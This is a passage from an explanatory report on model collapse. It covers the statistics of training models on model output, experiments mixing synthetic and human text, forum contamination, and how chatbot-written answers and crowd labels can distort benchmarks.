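Statisticians normally correct the shortfall by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. This keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in any single chain still shrinks towards zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. A generation of each leaves 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance, so the variance in a typical chain shrinks, while in a few chains it grows enough to keep the average constant. With the corrected estimate and 100 numbers per generation, a typical chain has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations.

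Suresh and colleagues proved that the number of generations this takes grows in proportion to the sample size, *n*. A typical chain loses half its variance after about 0.7*n* generations, or 70 generations for samples of 100 and 700,000 for samples of a million. They conclude that forgetting takes a long time in such simple cases if each model fits its data about as well as possible. No developer will release 700,000 generations of a chatbot, so chance alone should not noticeably narrow a model's common behaviour.

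### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model that Meta had already trained on a large collection of text. They trained it further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they gave it passages of 64 tokens and had it write the next 64 for each, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained a new model on that dataset, had it write the next one, and continued this way for nine generations.

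Each model's score was its perplexity on real articles, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. Perplexity was 115 before the extra training and 34 after training on the real articles. In the chain of models that learned only from model output, it rose again by 20 to 28 points. That was still below 115, so the later models had kept part of what the first one learned.

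The writing got much worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about church architecture, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Later models also wrote some sentences that the first model would almost never have produced, so they were adding errors as well as losing rare material. Penalising repeated phrases did not help and doubled the perplexity compared with the original.

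The loss was small when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles. Those models made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the human text may not fully explain the better result.

The setup was harsher than normal chatbot use. The models generated text with beam search, which keeps the most likely continuations at each step and discards the rest. Like a low temperature, this removes rare wording even when the model has learned it well. The researchers argue that larger models would also collapse, but they did not test any because of the energy required.

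In 2023, Sina Alemohammad and colleagues reported a similar decline in image generators. According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), they found that quality or diversity got steadily worse when each generation of models was trained with too little fresh real data. They named this Model Autophagy Disorder, after autophagy, the process in which a cell consumes parts of itself.

### Replacement and accumulation

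In the main language experiment, each new dataset replaced the one before it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They noted that training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 1 to 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3, presumably as both human text and model output accumulated. When they kept all earlier data and added each new model's output to it, language models and other generative models did not collapse.

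Suppose a model has to learn only one number, the average battery life of a phone, from *n* customers' reports. Its estimate will have a random error with variance *V*. The model then generates *n* reports of its own, scattered around its estimate the way the real ones were scattered around the true average.

Under replacement, the second model trains only on the invented reports. It inherits the first model's error and adds a new, independent one, also with variance *V*. The variances of independent errors add, so the total variance is 2*V* after two generations and *tV* after *t* generations.

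Under accumulation, the second model averages the real and invented reports together. The invented ones are half of the data, so their new random error counts for only half as much. Halving an error divides its variance by four, and the second generation therefore adds *V*/4. The third batch is a third of the data and adds *V*/9. After *t* generations:

total variance = *V* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²)

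This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

The same limit applies to linear regression, which predicts a number from several measurements. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, gives exact formulas for the expected squared error on new examples, beyond their unavoidable noise. If each generation has *T* examples with *d* measurements each, and the noise has variance *σ*², the error after *t* generations of replacement is:

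*tσ*²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

With *d* = 10 measurements per example and *T* = 111 examples per generation, replacing the old data each time produces an error of 0.1*σ*² after one generation and 5*σ*² after 50, where *σ*² is the noise variance. If the data accumulate instead, the *k*th generation adds *σ*²*d* / (*k*(*kT* − *d* − 1)), so the total stays below 0.17*σ*². Ott also proved that under replacement, with three or more measurements, the fitted model almost certainly drifts ever further from the truth.

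Accumulation limits the harm, but the invented reports still contribute nothing. Each new model trains on more data than the last but has a slightly larger error. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that a developer in this position would do better to ignore every report after the first batch.

### When only part of the new data is model output

Amin and colleagues, who work at Google Research, also studied a case much closer to a forum. The developer keeps all the old data, and a fixed share of every new batch, *α*, is model output. The rest is human, and nothing marks which is which. If *V*ₜ is the variance of the error after batch *t*, then:

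*V*ₜ = ((*t* − 1 + *α*)/*t*)² × *V*ₜ₋₁ + *V*/*t*²

If all the new data is model output, *α* is 1 and the formula gives the sum above. If all of it is human, *α* is 0 and the variance falls to *V*/*t*, as in an ordinary survey. The table compares these cases to replacement and to a share of 10%, with errors scaled so that the first model's squared error is 1.

| Generation | Model output replaces old data | Old data kept, new data all model output | Old data kept, new data 10% model output | All data human |
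|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

With 10% model output, the error falls almost as fast as with human data. For any share *α* of model output below one half, the error is eventually about 1/(1 − 2*α*) times the error from the same amount of human data. That is 1.25 times for a share of 10%, twice for 25% and five times for 40%. Above one half, the error falls at a slower rate. At 90%, collecting a hundred times as much data reduces the squared error by only about 60%, compared with 99% for human data alone.

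Rare cases can fare even worse when a model has to choose between answers. If a question appears only once on average in a large training set, more than a third of such sets won't contain it at all. A model trained on one of those sets has to guess and may be wrong. When the question does appear in later datasets, it sometimes comes with the human answer and sometimes with the model's wrong one. An ordinary learning method adopts whichever answer is more common.

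If model output supplies 60% of the later answers, there is a 20% chance that the wrong answer takes the lead at the start and never loses it. At 90% model output, the chance is 80%. If the share is one half or less, the correct answer eventually catches up. This is why a model trained in the ordinary way can stop improving once model output makes up more than half of new data, even though human answers keep arriving, as Amin and colleagues found.

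Some methods eventually learn the right answer as long as model output makes up less than 100% of the new data. One compares every answer in the new data with what the previous model would have said. If the two differ, a person must have written the answer, so the method can rely on it. But the developer has to know which model wrote the model output, and a forum's users paste in text from many companies' chatbots, often in several versions.

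### Many models learning from one another

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) studies what happens when many models learn from each other's output. It represents them as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means the second learns from the first. A source of human data has arrows leading out but none leading in.

A model that learns only from another model's output can still do well if the other model learned from reliable data. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers. But a model that learns only from itself collapses, and so does any model that learns from it, even one that also gets reliable data, because the first model's errors keep growing and the second keeps learning them.

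Here collapse means doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of human data. The result is reassuring for forums as long as every chatbot whose text ends up there has learned from human writing, directly or through other models. The main commercial chatbots meet that condition, since developers train them on large collections of human text from before 2023. But the theorems cover fairly simple statistical models, and the condition limits the error without making it as small as it would be with human data alone.

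### Can a tiny share stop progress?

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion, which they call "strong model collapse". In their setting, the developer trains a regression model on human data mixed with a small share of model output, then enlarges the dataset while keeping that share the same. Beyond some point, more data no longer improves the model. Ott reports that as little as 0.1% model output can cause this, while some other papers that cite the result give 1%. The result concerns how much a model gains from more data and doesn't involve successive generations of models trained on each other's output, so it doesn't mean that 0.1% model output ruins a model.

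The battery example shows how a small share can have this effect. Suppose the true average is 10 hours, individual reports typically vary by 2 hours, and a chatbot's invented reports average 12 hours. If 1% of reports are invented, the overall average moves towards 10.02 hours instead of 10 as reports accumulate. The random error is 2 hours divided by the square root of the number of reports, so at 10,000 reports it falls to 0.02 hours, the same size as the error from the invented reports. After that, extra reports hardly help. If only 0.1% are invented, the average moves towards 10.002 hours, and extra reports hardly help after about a million.

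Any fixed share of wrong data limits accuracy, so 0.1% and 1% are not thresholds in this example. A smaller share gives a better limit, which takes more data to reach. A remaining error of 0.02 hours would not matter to anyone buying a phone. But model developers collect trillions of tokens to get small improvements, so even a small remaining error could matter to them.

Amin and colleagues found no such limit with a share of 10%. Their result differs because each model in their setting learns from a growing set of mostly human data, so its invented reports move closer to the truth. In the battery example above, by contrast, the chatbot's answer never changes from 12 hours.

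Dohmatob and colleagues also found that making a model larger can worsen the problem while the model is still too small to fit its training data exactly. Ott attributes this to larger models fitting traces of model output that are too subtle for people to notice.

### What counts as collapse

Ott reports that Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted at least eight definitions of model collapse in the literature. They argue in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) that the competing definitions have led people to confuse several different failures, and that many predictions of catastrophe depend on unrealistic training conditions.

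The table shows how four of the definitions apply to the simple cases above.

| Meaning of collapse | Model output replaces old data | Old data kept, new data all model output | Old data kept, new data 10% model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error grows without limit | Yes | No | No |
| Variety disappears | Yes, unless the datasets grow fast enough, for example by 5% per generation | No | No |
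| More data stops reducing the error | Yes | Yes | No |
| The error is far above that from the same amount of human data | Yes | Yes | No, about 25% above |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues can therefore say that accumulation avoids collapse, while the second case is collapse under Wu, Zhou and Su's definition. Both groups are right about the mathematics. The fourth definition is more useful to a developer deciding whether to pay for human text, because it compares the outcome with what that text would have achieved. The first is more useful for judging whether future models could become worse than today's.

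A single chain can count as collapsed by one measure and not by another. Shumailov and colleagues proved that a chain of normal distributions moves arbitrarily far from the original on average, while Ott proved that the distance settles at a finite value in almost every individual chain. Both results hold because a few chains that move very far raise the average. If the datasets stay the same size or grow by only a fixed amount each time, the variance still shrinks to zero in almost every chain, so these chains lose their variety even though their distance from the original stays finite.

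Xie and Hu write that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. This is true when the developers of a chain of models have thrown away the human data, because a word that has vanished cannot return. But a developer who still has the data can train a new model on it.

### Which assumptions fit a forum

Model output mostly adds to a forum's human answers rather than replacing them. A new model-written answer about pandas, for example, does not remove a similar answer from 2015. Old threads usually stay online with their dates, and developers have copies of millions of answers from before ChatGPT.

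The share of model output varies widely between sites. If Amin and colleagues' formula applied to these sites, a 2% share, roughly Pangram's figure for Reddit replies, would raise the squared error by about 4%. Pangram's 11.6% for Reddit's opening posts would raise it by about 30%. Quora's estimated 40% would multiply it by five, and the more cautious estimate of 48% would multiply it by 25. These numbers come from a problem far simpler than language, so they are not forecasts of how much worse a chatbot would get. But they show how quickly the error grows as the share approaches one half.

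The formula also assumes that every batch is the same size. Stack Overflow now receives so few questions that a new batch of posts is tiny compared with the archive and can hardly damage it, even if models wrote all of them.

Forums are closer to Dohmatob and colleagues' assumption in one respect. Model output accumulates on them too, so a wrong answer that a user pasted in from a 2023 chatbot is still there after chatbots have improved.

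In one respect, forums should do better than the theory suggests. These calculations add random samples of each model's output to the next dataset. On a forum, a person may ask a chatbot three times, run the code and post only the version that works. This keeps some errors out of the next dataset, at least for questions where people can check the answer. It probably doesn't restore rare phrasing or unusual opinions, because a user who wants working code has no reason to look for them.

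The extra error depends on the share of model output in the training set, which filtering by votes or with a quality classifier can raise above the share on the forum. If the classifier was trained on chatbot replies, as the one used for *Olmo 3* was, a 10% share on the forum could become 20% in the training set. By the same formula, the extra squared error would then rise from 25% to 67%.

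## Does this damage appear when real web text is mixed with model output?

In most experiments that resemble real training, mixing model output into human text does little damage, and carefully produced synthetic data often improves the model. But the researchers generated the model output themselves. Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on forum posts, where the output comes from unknown chatbots and is often unchecked.

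### Known shares of model output

*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) reports a test of how the share of model output in the training data affects the damage. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on 2,000 Wikipedia passages and had it write new ones. They mixed these with fresh human passages in a fixed proportion, keeping the total at 2,000, and trained a new copy of GPT-2 on the mixture. They repeated this for seven generations. With human passages alone, perplexity on real articles stayed at about 33.5. The table shows how much each mixture added to that.

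| Share of model output | Added perplexity, first generation | Added perplexity, seventh generation |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 15.5 | 93.5 |

When model output made up 25% of the training text, perplexity was only 3% higher after seven generations, and most of that increase came in the first. Training on model output alone nearly quadrupled perplexity. The researchers also had five GPT-2 models write the passages instead of one, which is closer to a forum full of different chatbots. This made no difference when model output made up 50% of the training text.

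The model output in the mixtures may be even less harmful than the table suggests, because each generated passage replaced a human one. A model trained on 1,500 human passages will probably do worse than one trained on 2,000, even with no model output added. The researchers did not train a model on only the human part of each mixture, so their results can't separate the effect of adding model output from the effect of removing human text.

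### The scaling study

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the researchers only trained the existing model further. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models from scratch. These models had 100 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens of text.

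The researchers used unfiltered Common Crawl as their human text and Mistral 7B, a small open model, to make three kinds of synthetic data. Mistral rewrote Common Crawl pages in clear prose like Wikipedia's for the first kind and as questions and answers for the second. For the third, it wrote textbook chapters from keywords and outlines that the researchers drew from the crawl. They then measured each model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, on 14 kinds of English text and on Wikipedia articles.

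| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Only rephrased pages | No better |
| 33% or 67% rephrased pages, the rest web text | Better; with 33% and a lot of data, up to 5 to 10 times faster to the same loss |
| Only textbook chapters | Clearly worse |
| 67% textbook chapters, the rest web text | Worse |
| 33% textbook chapters, the rest web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

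Kang and colleagues conclude that rephrased text did no harm and that textbook-style text showed the pattern collapse papers predict. The last row complicates the second conclusion, because when textbook chapters made up a third of the text, they hurt only the models trained on little data.

They also estimated what would happen with far more data and larger models, using a formula that fits such results well:

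loss = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The researchers fitted the constants *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* separately for each mixture. A simpler version with only the data term, fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, predicted the loss at 200 billion to within 0.41%. Dohmatob and colleagues' theory of strong model collapse implies that adding model output should raise *E*, but Kang and colleagues estimated a lower *E* for every mixture than for web text alone. That is evidence against applying the theory directly to pretraining, though estimating *E* means extrapolating far beyond the models and amounts of data used in the experiments.

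About 400 further models covered ten shares of model output between 0% and 100%. For pages rephrased in the style of Wikipedia, the best share was consistently about 30%. No share between 20% and 50% was tested, so the 30% figure is presumably an interpolation. For textbook chapters, the best share was often under 5% for small models with little data, and it grew with scale.

Kang and colleagues don't establish why rephrasing is safer. By word frequencies, the raw web pages were closer to the test text than the synthetic text was, so similarity to the test text doesn't explain it. A plausible reason is that a rephrased page keeps the facts and subject that a person chose, while a 7-billion-parameter model has to supply nearly everything in a textbook chapter. The web text was also unfiltered, so rewriting it probably removed a lot of clutter. The study covers a single round of training, and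 the synthetic data would help less alongside carefully selected web pages.

### Prompts and generators

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared ways of rephrasing web pages. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half synthetic and half from original pages, and averaged each model's scores on 12 tests. A model trained only on the carefully filtered web pages from *DataComp-LM* scored 13.8.

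The choice of prompt affected scores most. Pages rewritten as mathematics problems with worked solutions scored 15.3, tables with a question 14.8, FAQs 14.5 and tutorials 14.3. Pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.1, which beat the original pages alone (11.8) but not the *DataComp-LM* pages.

The size of the model doing the rewriting hardly mattered. With the mathematics prompt, a 1-billion-parameter model produced better training text than a 27-billion one. Kang and colleagues had similarly found that an 8-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a 70-billion one. Old chatbots' forum answers may still be worse for training than new ones', because a chatbot answering from memory has to know the answer, whereas a rewriting model can take its facts from the page.

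Niklaus and colleagues had several models write mathematics problems and got better results from training on SmolLM2's text than on Qwen 3's. They attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's text. Of 10,000 texts by Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same word, "Problem:". SmolLM2 was sloppier, and in a smaller sample only 68% of its texts contained a complete solution, compared with all of Qwen 3's.

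Niklaus and colleagues also found that mixtures of 60% to 80% synthetic data worked best, about twice Kang and colleagues' figure. But Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary text, while many of Niklaus and colleagues' tests consist of questions, which favors training text full of questions and answers.

### Repeated rounds with a strong checker

Both studies trained on synthetic data only once. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied repeated rounds at a later stage of training, when a model learns to follow instructions. They started with verified human examples and kept them throughout. In each round, the current model wrote new questions, and a much stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, checked and corrected the answers. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original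 model on everything collected so far.

When models wrote their own training questions in two common ways, all five models tested scored 0.5 to 0.9 points lower after five rounds, averaged over four reasoning tests, than the same models trained on the human examples alone. Checking the answers did not prevent the lower scores, because the models kept writing questions about what they could already do.

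In their own method, Luo and colleagues identify a model's weak skills from the questions it gets wrong and request new questions on those skills. They then have the model answer each new question several times and keep the questions on which its plausible answers disagree moderately. Models trained this way scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than models trained on human examples alone. One model continued for nine rounds and improved in every round, but by less each time. Some of the gain presumably came from gpt-5-mini's knowledge, as the researchers acknowledge.

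### Why forum posts are different

A lab that produces synthetic data knows which model wrote it, what prompt it used and which page it started from. It can choose how much synthetic data to mix in, discard bad batches and keep the human original. A company that scrapes a forum knows none of this about the model output it collects.

An engineer might correctly answer the programmer whose dates pandas reads in the wrong order. If a laboratory has a model rewrite that answer as a tutorial, the fix still comes from the engineer. On a forum, someone may instead paste in a reply that a chatbot produced from the question alone. That reply resembles the textbook chapters more than the rephrased pages, since its facts come from the model. A user who has a chatbot polish his own answer is doing something closer to rephrasing, so Kang and colleagues' results are more reassuring about edited posts than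 about pasted ones.

These experiments don't cover some kinds of forum posts. Kang and colleagues asked for accurate textbooks, while a marketer may ask for a believable story about a supplement. Marketers also repeat their claims. A model is unlikely to learn any one mistake from a hundred chatbot answers that each contain a different one, but it learns a false claim that appears in a hundred posts.

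### Web text from before and after ChatGPT

Hugging Face's *FineWeb* project came close to a test of accidental contamination in 2024. The researchers trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each of 96 Common Crawl archives, using 27 billion tokens per model. They also found that phrases ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", became much more common after the spring of 2023, yet models trained on the latest archives did well. They concluded that model output did not seem to do drastic harm, but were unsure whether this would hold for much larger training runs. They could not explain why some older archives did much worse than others, so a small loss from model output would have been impossible to detect. The share of model output was also low, since Pew's data put it at only about 11% even in July 2026.

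Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small model on each year of web text, in one collection up to 2025, and tested every model on every year. Models did worse the further the test year was from their training year, especially when the test year came later. These results don't isolate the effect of model output, because topics, websites and Common Crawl's coverage changed too, and the drift began long before 2022. The test text for recent years also contains model output, which a model trained on the same year's text may predict easily.

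The nearest experiment on social media posts compared them by popularity and length. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B further on posts from X dated 2021 to 2023. One set contained short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, and the other contained long posts with none. Accuracy on school science questions, which the models reasoned through step by step, fell from 77.2% before this training to 72.1% after the long, ignored posts, 69.3% after an equal mixture and 57.2% after the short, popular ones. Further training on clean text repaired only part of the damage.

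Since most of these posts were probably human-written, the experiment shows that a model can get much worse without model output in its training data. It also suggests that choosing posts by popularity can do harm. But people on X react to posts for many reasons, so these results may not apply to programmers voting on code.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to train models on forum text from before and after 2022 while separating the effect of model output from other changes. None appears to add known shares of typical chatbot posts to human forum text.

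Researchers could test this on a Stack Exchange archive, because people wrote almost every answer posted before late 2022. They could have chatbots of different ages answer the same questions, leave the replies unchecked, and include some posts that promote products. They could then replace 2%, 10%, 25% or 40% of the human answers with this chatbot text and train the same model on each mixture. For each mixture, they would also need to train a model on only the remaining human answers, to show whether the chatbot answers do harm or are just useless. The test should use human answers the model has not seen, with separate scores for common and rare subjects.

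That makes nine datasets, including the purely human one, or 27 models with three runs per dataset. Hugging Face's 192 models took just over 60,000 GPU-hours, about 310 each, so 27 models of that size would need roughly 8,500. Stack Exchange alone may not have enough text to train models that large, but researchers could add the same set of old web pages to every dataset. Cost is a stronger reason not to test several generations at full scale, which *LLM Web Dynamics* (2025) calls extremely expensive because it requires repeated retraining.

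A second experiment could use real posts. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, counted how often 56 words that chatbots overuse appeared in 3.8 million answers from 170 sites. After 2022, use of these words rose about 29% relative to comparable words on the third of sites where the fewest answers had been edited soon after posting, but did not rise on the third with the most editing. Researchers could train models on old and new answers from both groups and compare the changes using difference-in-differences. The result would still be uncertain, because Liu could not observe who used a chatbot, and editing may have removed these words without removing the model output.

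### Training methods that tolerate more model output

Developers could also change how a model learns. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) observe that a model is unusually confident about text it wrote itself. In ordinary training, each token adds −log *p* to the loss, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. Their method therefore adds nothing for a token when *p* is above a threshold, usually 0.9. In the sentence about the bread, "oven" had a probability of 70%, so the model would still learn from it. If the model gave the second "the" in "out of the" a probability of 95%, it would not learn from that word.

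The researchers tested this on two models of about 1 billion parameters in six stages. At each stage, the model rewrote all its earlier training text, and the researchers added a fixed-size batch of new human text. The human share fell from 100% to 50%, then 33%, and finally about 17%. They measured whether the model still preferred true statements from the first batch to false ones, and counted accuracy below 75% as failure (guessing would give 50%). With ordinary training, a Llama model failed between the first and second generations. With the new method, it failed after three. The researchers report that the new method tolerated 2.3 times more model output, although their conclusion gives a factor of 1.7.

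The factor describes how long one small model retained one batch of text. On a broader set of four tests, the new method raised the Llama model's average after five rounds of added model output from 52.9% to 55.5%, below the 58.8% from ordinary training on human text alone. A Gemma model gained only 0.8 points. Each model was trained on its own output, and the researchers leave mixtures of many models' output for future work. A new model may not be especially confident when predicting text from another company's chatbot, and it will also ignore predictable words in human writing.

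Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, used a detector's scores to decide how often each text should appear in training. Their small models did better when trained this way on equal amounts of human and synthetic text than when trained on the human text alone. The method needs a detector that works on the text in question, and getting one is also the main difficulty in cleaning datasets.

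### What rising scores show

The best models kept improving through 2026. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. The previous record was 169.

This is evidence against forecasts that model output on the web would soon make models worse in general. It doesn't show that contaminated forum text is harmless, because developers change computing power, training methods and data from one model to the next. Even if model output on forums had lowered Claude Fable 5.2's score by two points, the model would still have set a record on the index. Developers can also keep using forum archives from before 2023.

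The scores are weak evidence about later training sets, which will contain more model output. Visokay and colleagues estimate that its share of web pages is growing faster each year. *Position* criticises many predictions of collapse but accepts as valid the concern that large amounts of poor model output could hold back future progress.

### What averages hide

An average score can rise while a model gets much worse at something rare. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them about obscure facts. If accuracy on those 50 falls from 60% to 30% while accuracy on the rest rises from 80% to 82%, the average rises from 79.0% to 79.4%.

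Smaller versions of this damage have appeared in experiments. In Niklaus and colleagues' study, synthetic tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points and also raised the overall average, but the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell from 9.25 to 7.66. In Luo and colleagues' study, ordinary synthetic data made a Llama model better at school mathematics problems about money, which it already handled well, and worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. A language model assigned the skill labels, so the details are uncertain.

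Losing minority dialects is a plausible risk, because chatbots favour common wording, but these experiments don't measure it. Kang and colleagues averaged over standard English text, and Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that they used only standard English benchmarks. Kang and colleagues found that words rare in a training set, including Danish and Turkish ones, caused high loss when they appeared in the test text. No training set, including raw web text, covered all of these words, so mixing in more kinds of human writing would probably help.

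Developers can't avoid model output by going back to old text when they need information about new products. Thomas and colleagues trained a model to classify the causes of software security flaws, using a fixed number of examples labelled by experts. Its accuracy on the following year's flaws was 2.6 points higher when the examples came only from the latest year than when they came from all earlier years. A developer who stopped collecting forum posts in 2022 would lose this kind of benefit.

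Recent posts are also where a wrong chatbot answer can do the most damage. An old pandas question may have dozens of human answers across the web, and one bad reply hardly changes what a model learns from them. A question about a device released last month may have only three, two of them from chatbots without access to its manual. Benchmarks written before the device existed can't test for the mistake.

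## What happens to tests that rely on human text and human judges?

Testers usually score a language model by comparing its output with a reference answer or by asking people to judge it. The score can be misleading if the model has already seen the questions, usually in its training data (test leakage), or if a model produced the supposedly human answers or judgements (test contamination). Testers often deal with leakage by collecting new questions and answers, but recent text is the most likely to contain model output.

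Leakage is widespread. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained much of the question's wording and the correct answer. On another 100 MMLU questions, the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when the questions described their subjects indirectly instead of naming them, although indirect questions may be harder. Testers can keep their questions secret, replace them regularly or reword them. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) object that outsiders can't easily check results on a secret test, that regular replacement makes scores hard to compare over time, and that rewording tends to make a test easier and less useful. These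 measures also don't help if a chatbot wrote the reference answers.

### How contamination can reverse a ranking

Suppose testers have a set of forum comments that people have labelled polite or rude, and they score each model by how often it agrees with the labels. Model A agrees with human labels 80% of the time and with a certain chatbot's labels 95% of the time, perhaps because the same company trained both. Model B agrees with people 82% of the time and with the chatbot 85% of the time. Model B is better at predicting what people think. But if 30% of the labels came from the chatbot, the scores are:

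A: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 95% = 84.5%

B: 0.7 × 82% + 0.3 × 85% = 82.9%

Model A now leads, and because both scores went up, nothing looks wrong. The ranking reverses once the chatbot supplies more than a sixth of the labels. If both models agreed with the chatbot equally often, contamination would narrow the gap between them but never reverse their ranking.

Models tend to agree with one another. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared the labels that people and several models gave to replies to YouTube videos. On about 80% of the replies, the models agreed more with each other than with the people. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias when models judged whether answers to hard exam questions were correct. Google's Gemini favoured its own answers, OpenAI's reasoning models overrated one another's, and Anthropic's Claude overrated everyone's.

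### Reference answers from recent forum posts

Early forum tests such as ELI5, which Fan and colleagues built in 2019, are largely safe from contamination by model output. Their questions have been online for years, though, so newer tests use newer posts. *FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers five programming topics that first appeared on Stack Overflow in 2023 or later, such as LangChain, a toolkit for building software on top of language models. Its questions come from an October 2024 copy of the site, and all have an accepted answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, split each question and answer into about three key facts and checked whether software documentation supported them. The researchers dropped any question with an unsupported fact, which left 672.

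The documentation check should remove many wrong answers, including those where a chatbot invented a setting. But none of the selection steps checks whether a person wrote the answer. Stack Overflow bans chatbot answers, but moderators can't catch them all, and evidence from other Stack Exchange communities suggests that askers accept some of them.

A correct chatbot answer can still distort a test. When pandas reads a programmer's dates in the wrong order, an engineer might suggest `dayfirst=True` and a chatbot might suggest specifying the date format, both of which work. If the chatbot's reply becomes the reference answer, a model that suggests `dayfirst=True` loses marks for missing the expected fact, while a model that tends to answer like the chatbot gets full marks.

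Testers could compare each accepted answer with a chatbot's answer to the same question. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) used this method on 54,575 Stack Overflow questions, measuring how close users' answers were in meaning to GPT-3.5's. The paper treats greater similarity as consistent with AI help but not as proof. The evidence is even weaker for a single answer, because two correct fixes for the same bug will usually look alike.

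Detectors don't reliably distinguish model-written Reddit replies from human ones. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Fast-DetectGPT scored a GPT-4o reply as more machine-like than a human comment 79% of the time. For the other three models, the figure was only 55% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Crowd workers who use chatbots

Researchers also pay people on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific to label text, answer surveys or choose the better of two chatbot answers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowd workers to write text, 58 had done so to evaluate model output, and 44 had noticed responses that a model appeared to have written. People who worry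 about the problem were probably more likely to answer the survey, but the most experienced researchers reported model output more often, which suggests that others had missed it.

The best measurement of how often workers use chatbots comes from their own chat logs. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Workers had used ChatGPT on 1% of the submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 21 of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

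The logs cover only ChatGPT, and about three quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. But even if other chatbots tripled the figure to 3%, it would be far below the 17% needed to reverse the ranking in the example. The greater risk is that a particular dataset is much worse than average because a few heavy chatbot users did much of the work or because the task lends itself to chatbot use.

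In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in mid-2025. They flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk for repeatedly copying and pasting longer passages or saying they had used a chatbot. About 40% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may have run many of the accounts. Xu and Malkin also ran two other versions of the survey on Prolific and flagged only one of the 100 participants.

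Estimates also depend on what researchers count as a sign of chatbot use. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reported possible signs in 45% of participants in a Prolific study. Xu and Malkin describe that figure as an upper bound based on copying and pasting, which people also do for other reasons. Speed may also be a poor clue. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed model output, 28 cited unusually fast completion as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for other participants, although the difference could be due to chance.

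### Finding chatbot labels without knowing the right answer

Labels are harder to check than text, because a click on "toxic" has no wording for a detector to analyse. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers. Prolific's detector screens only open-ended questions.

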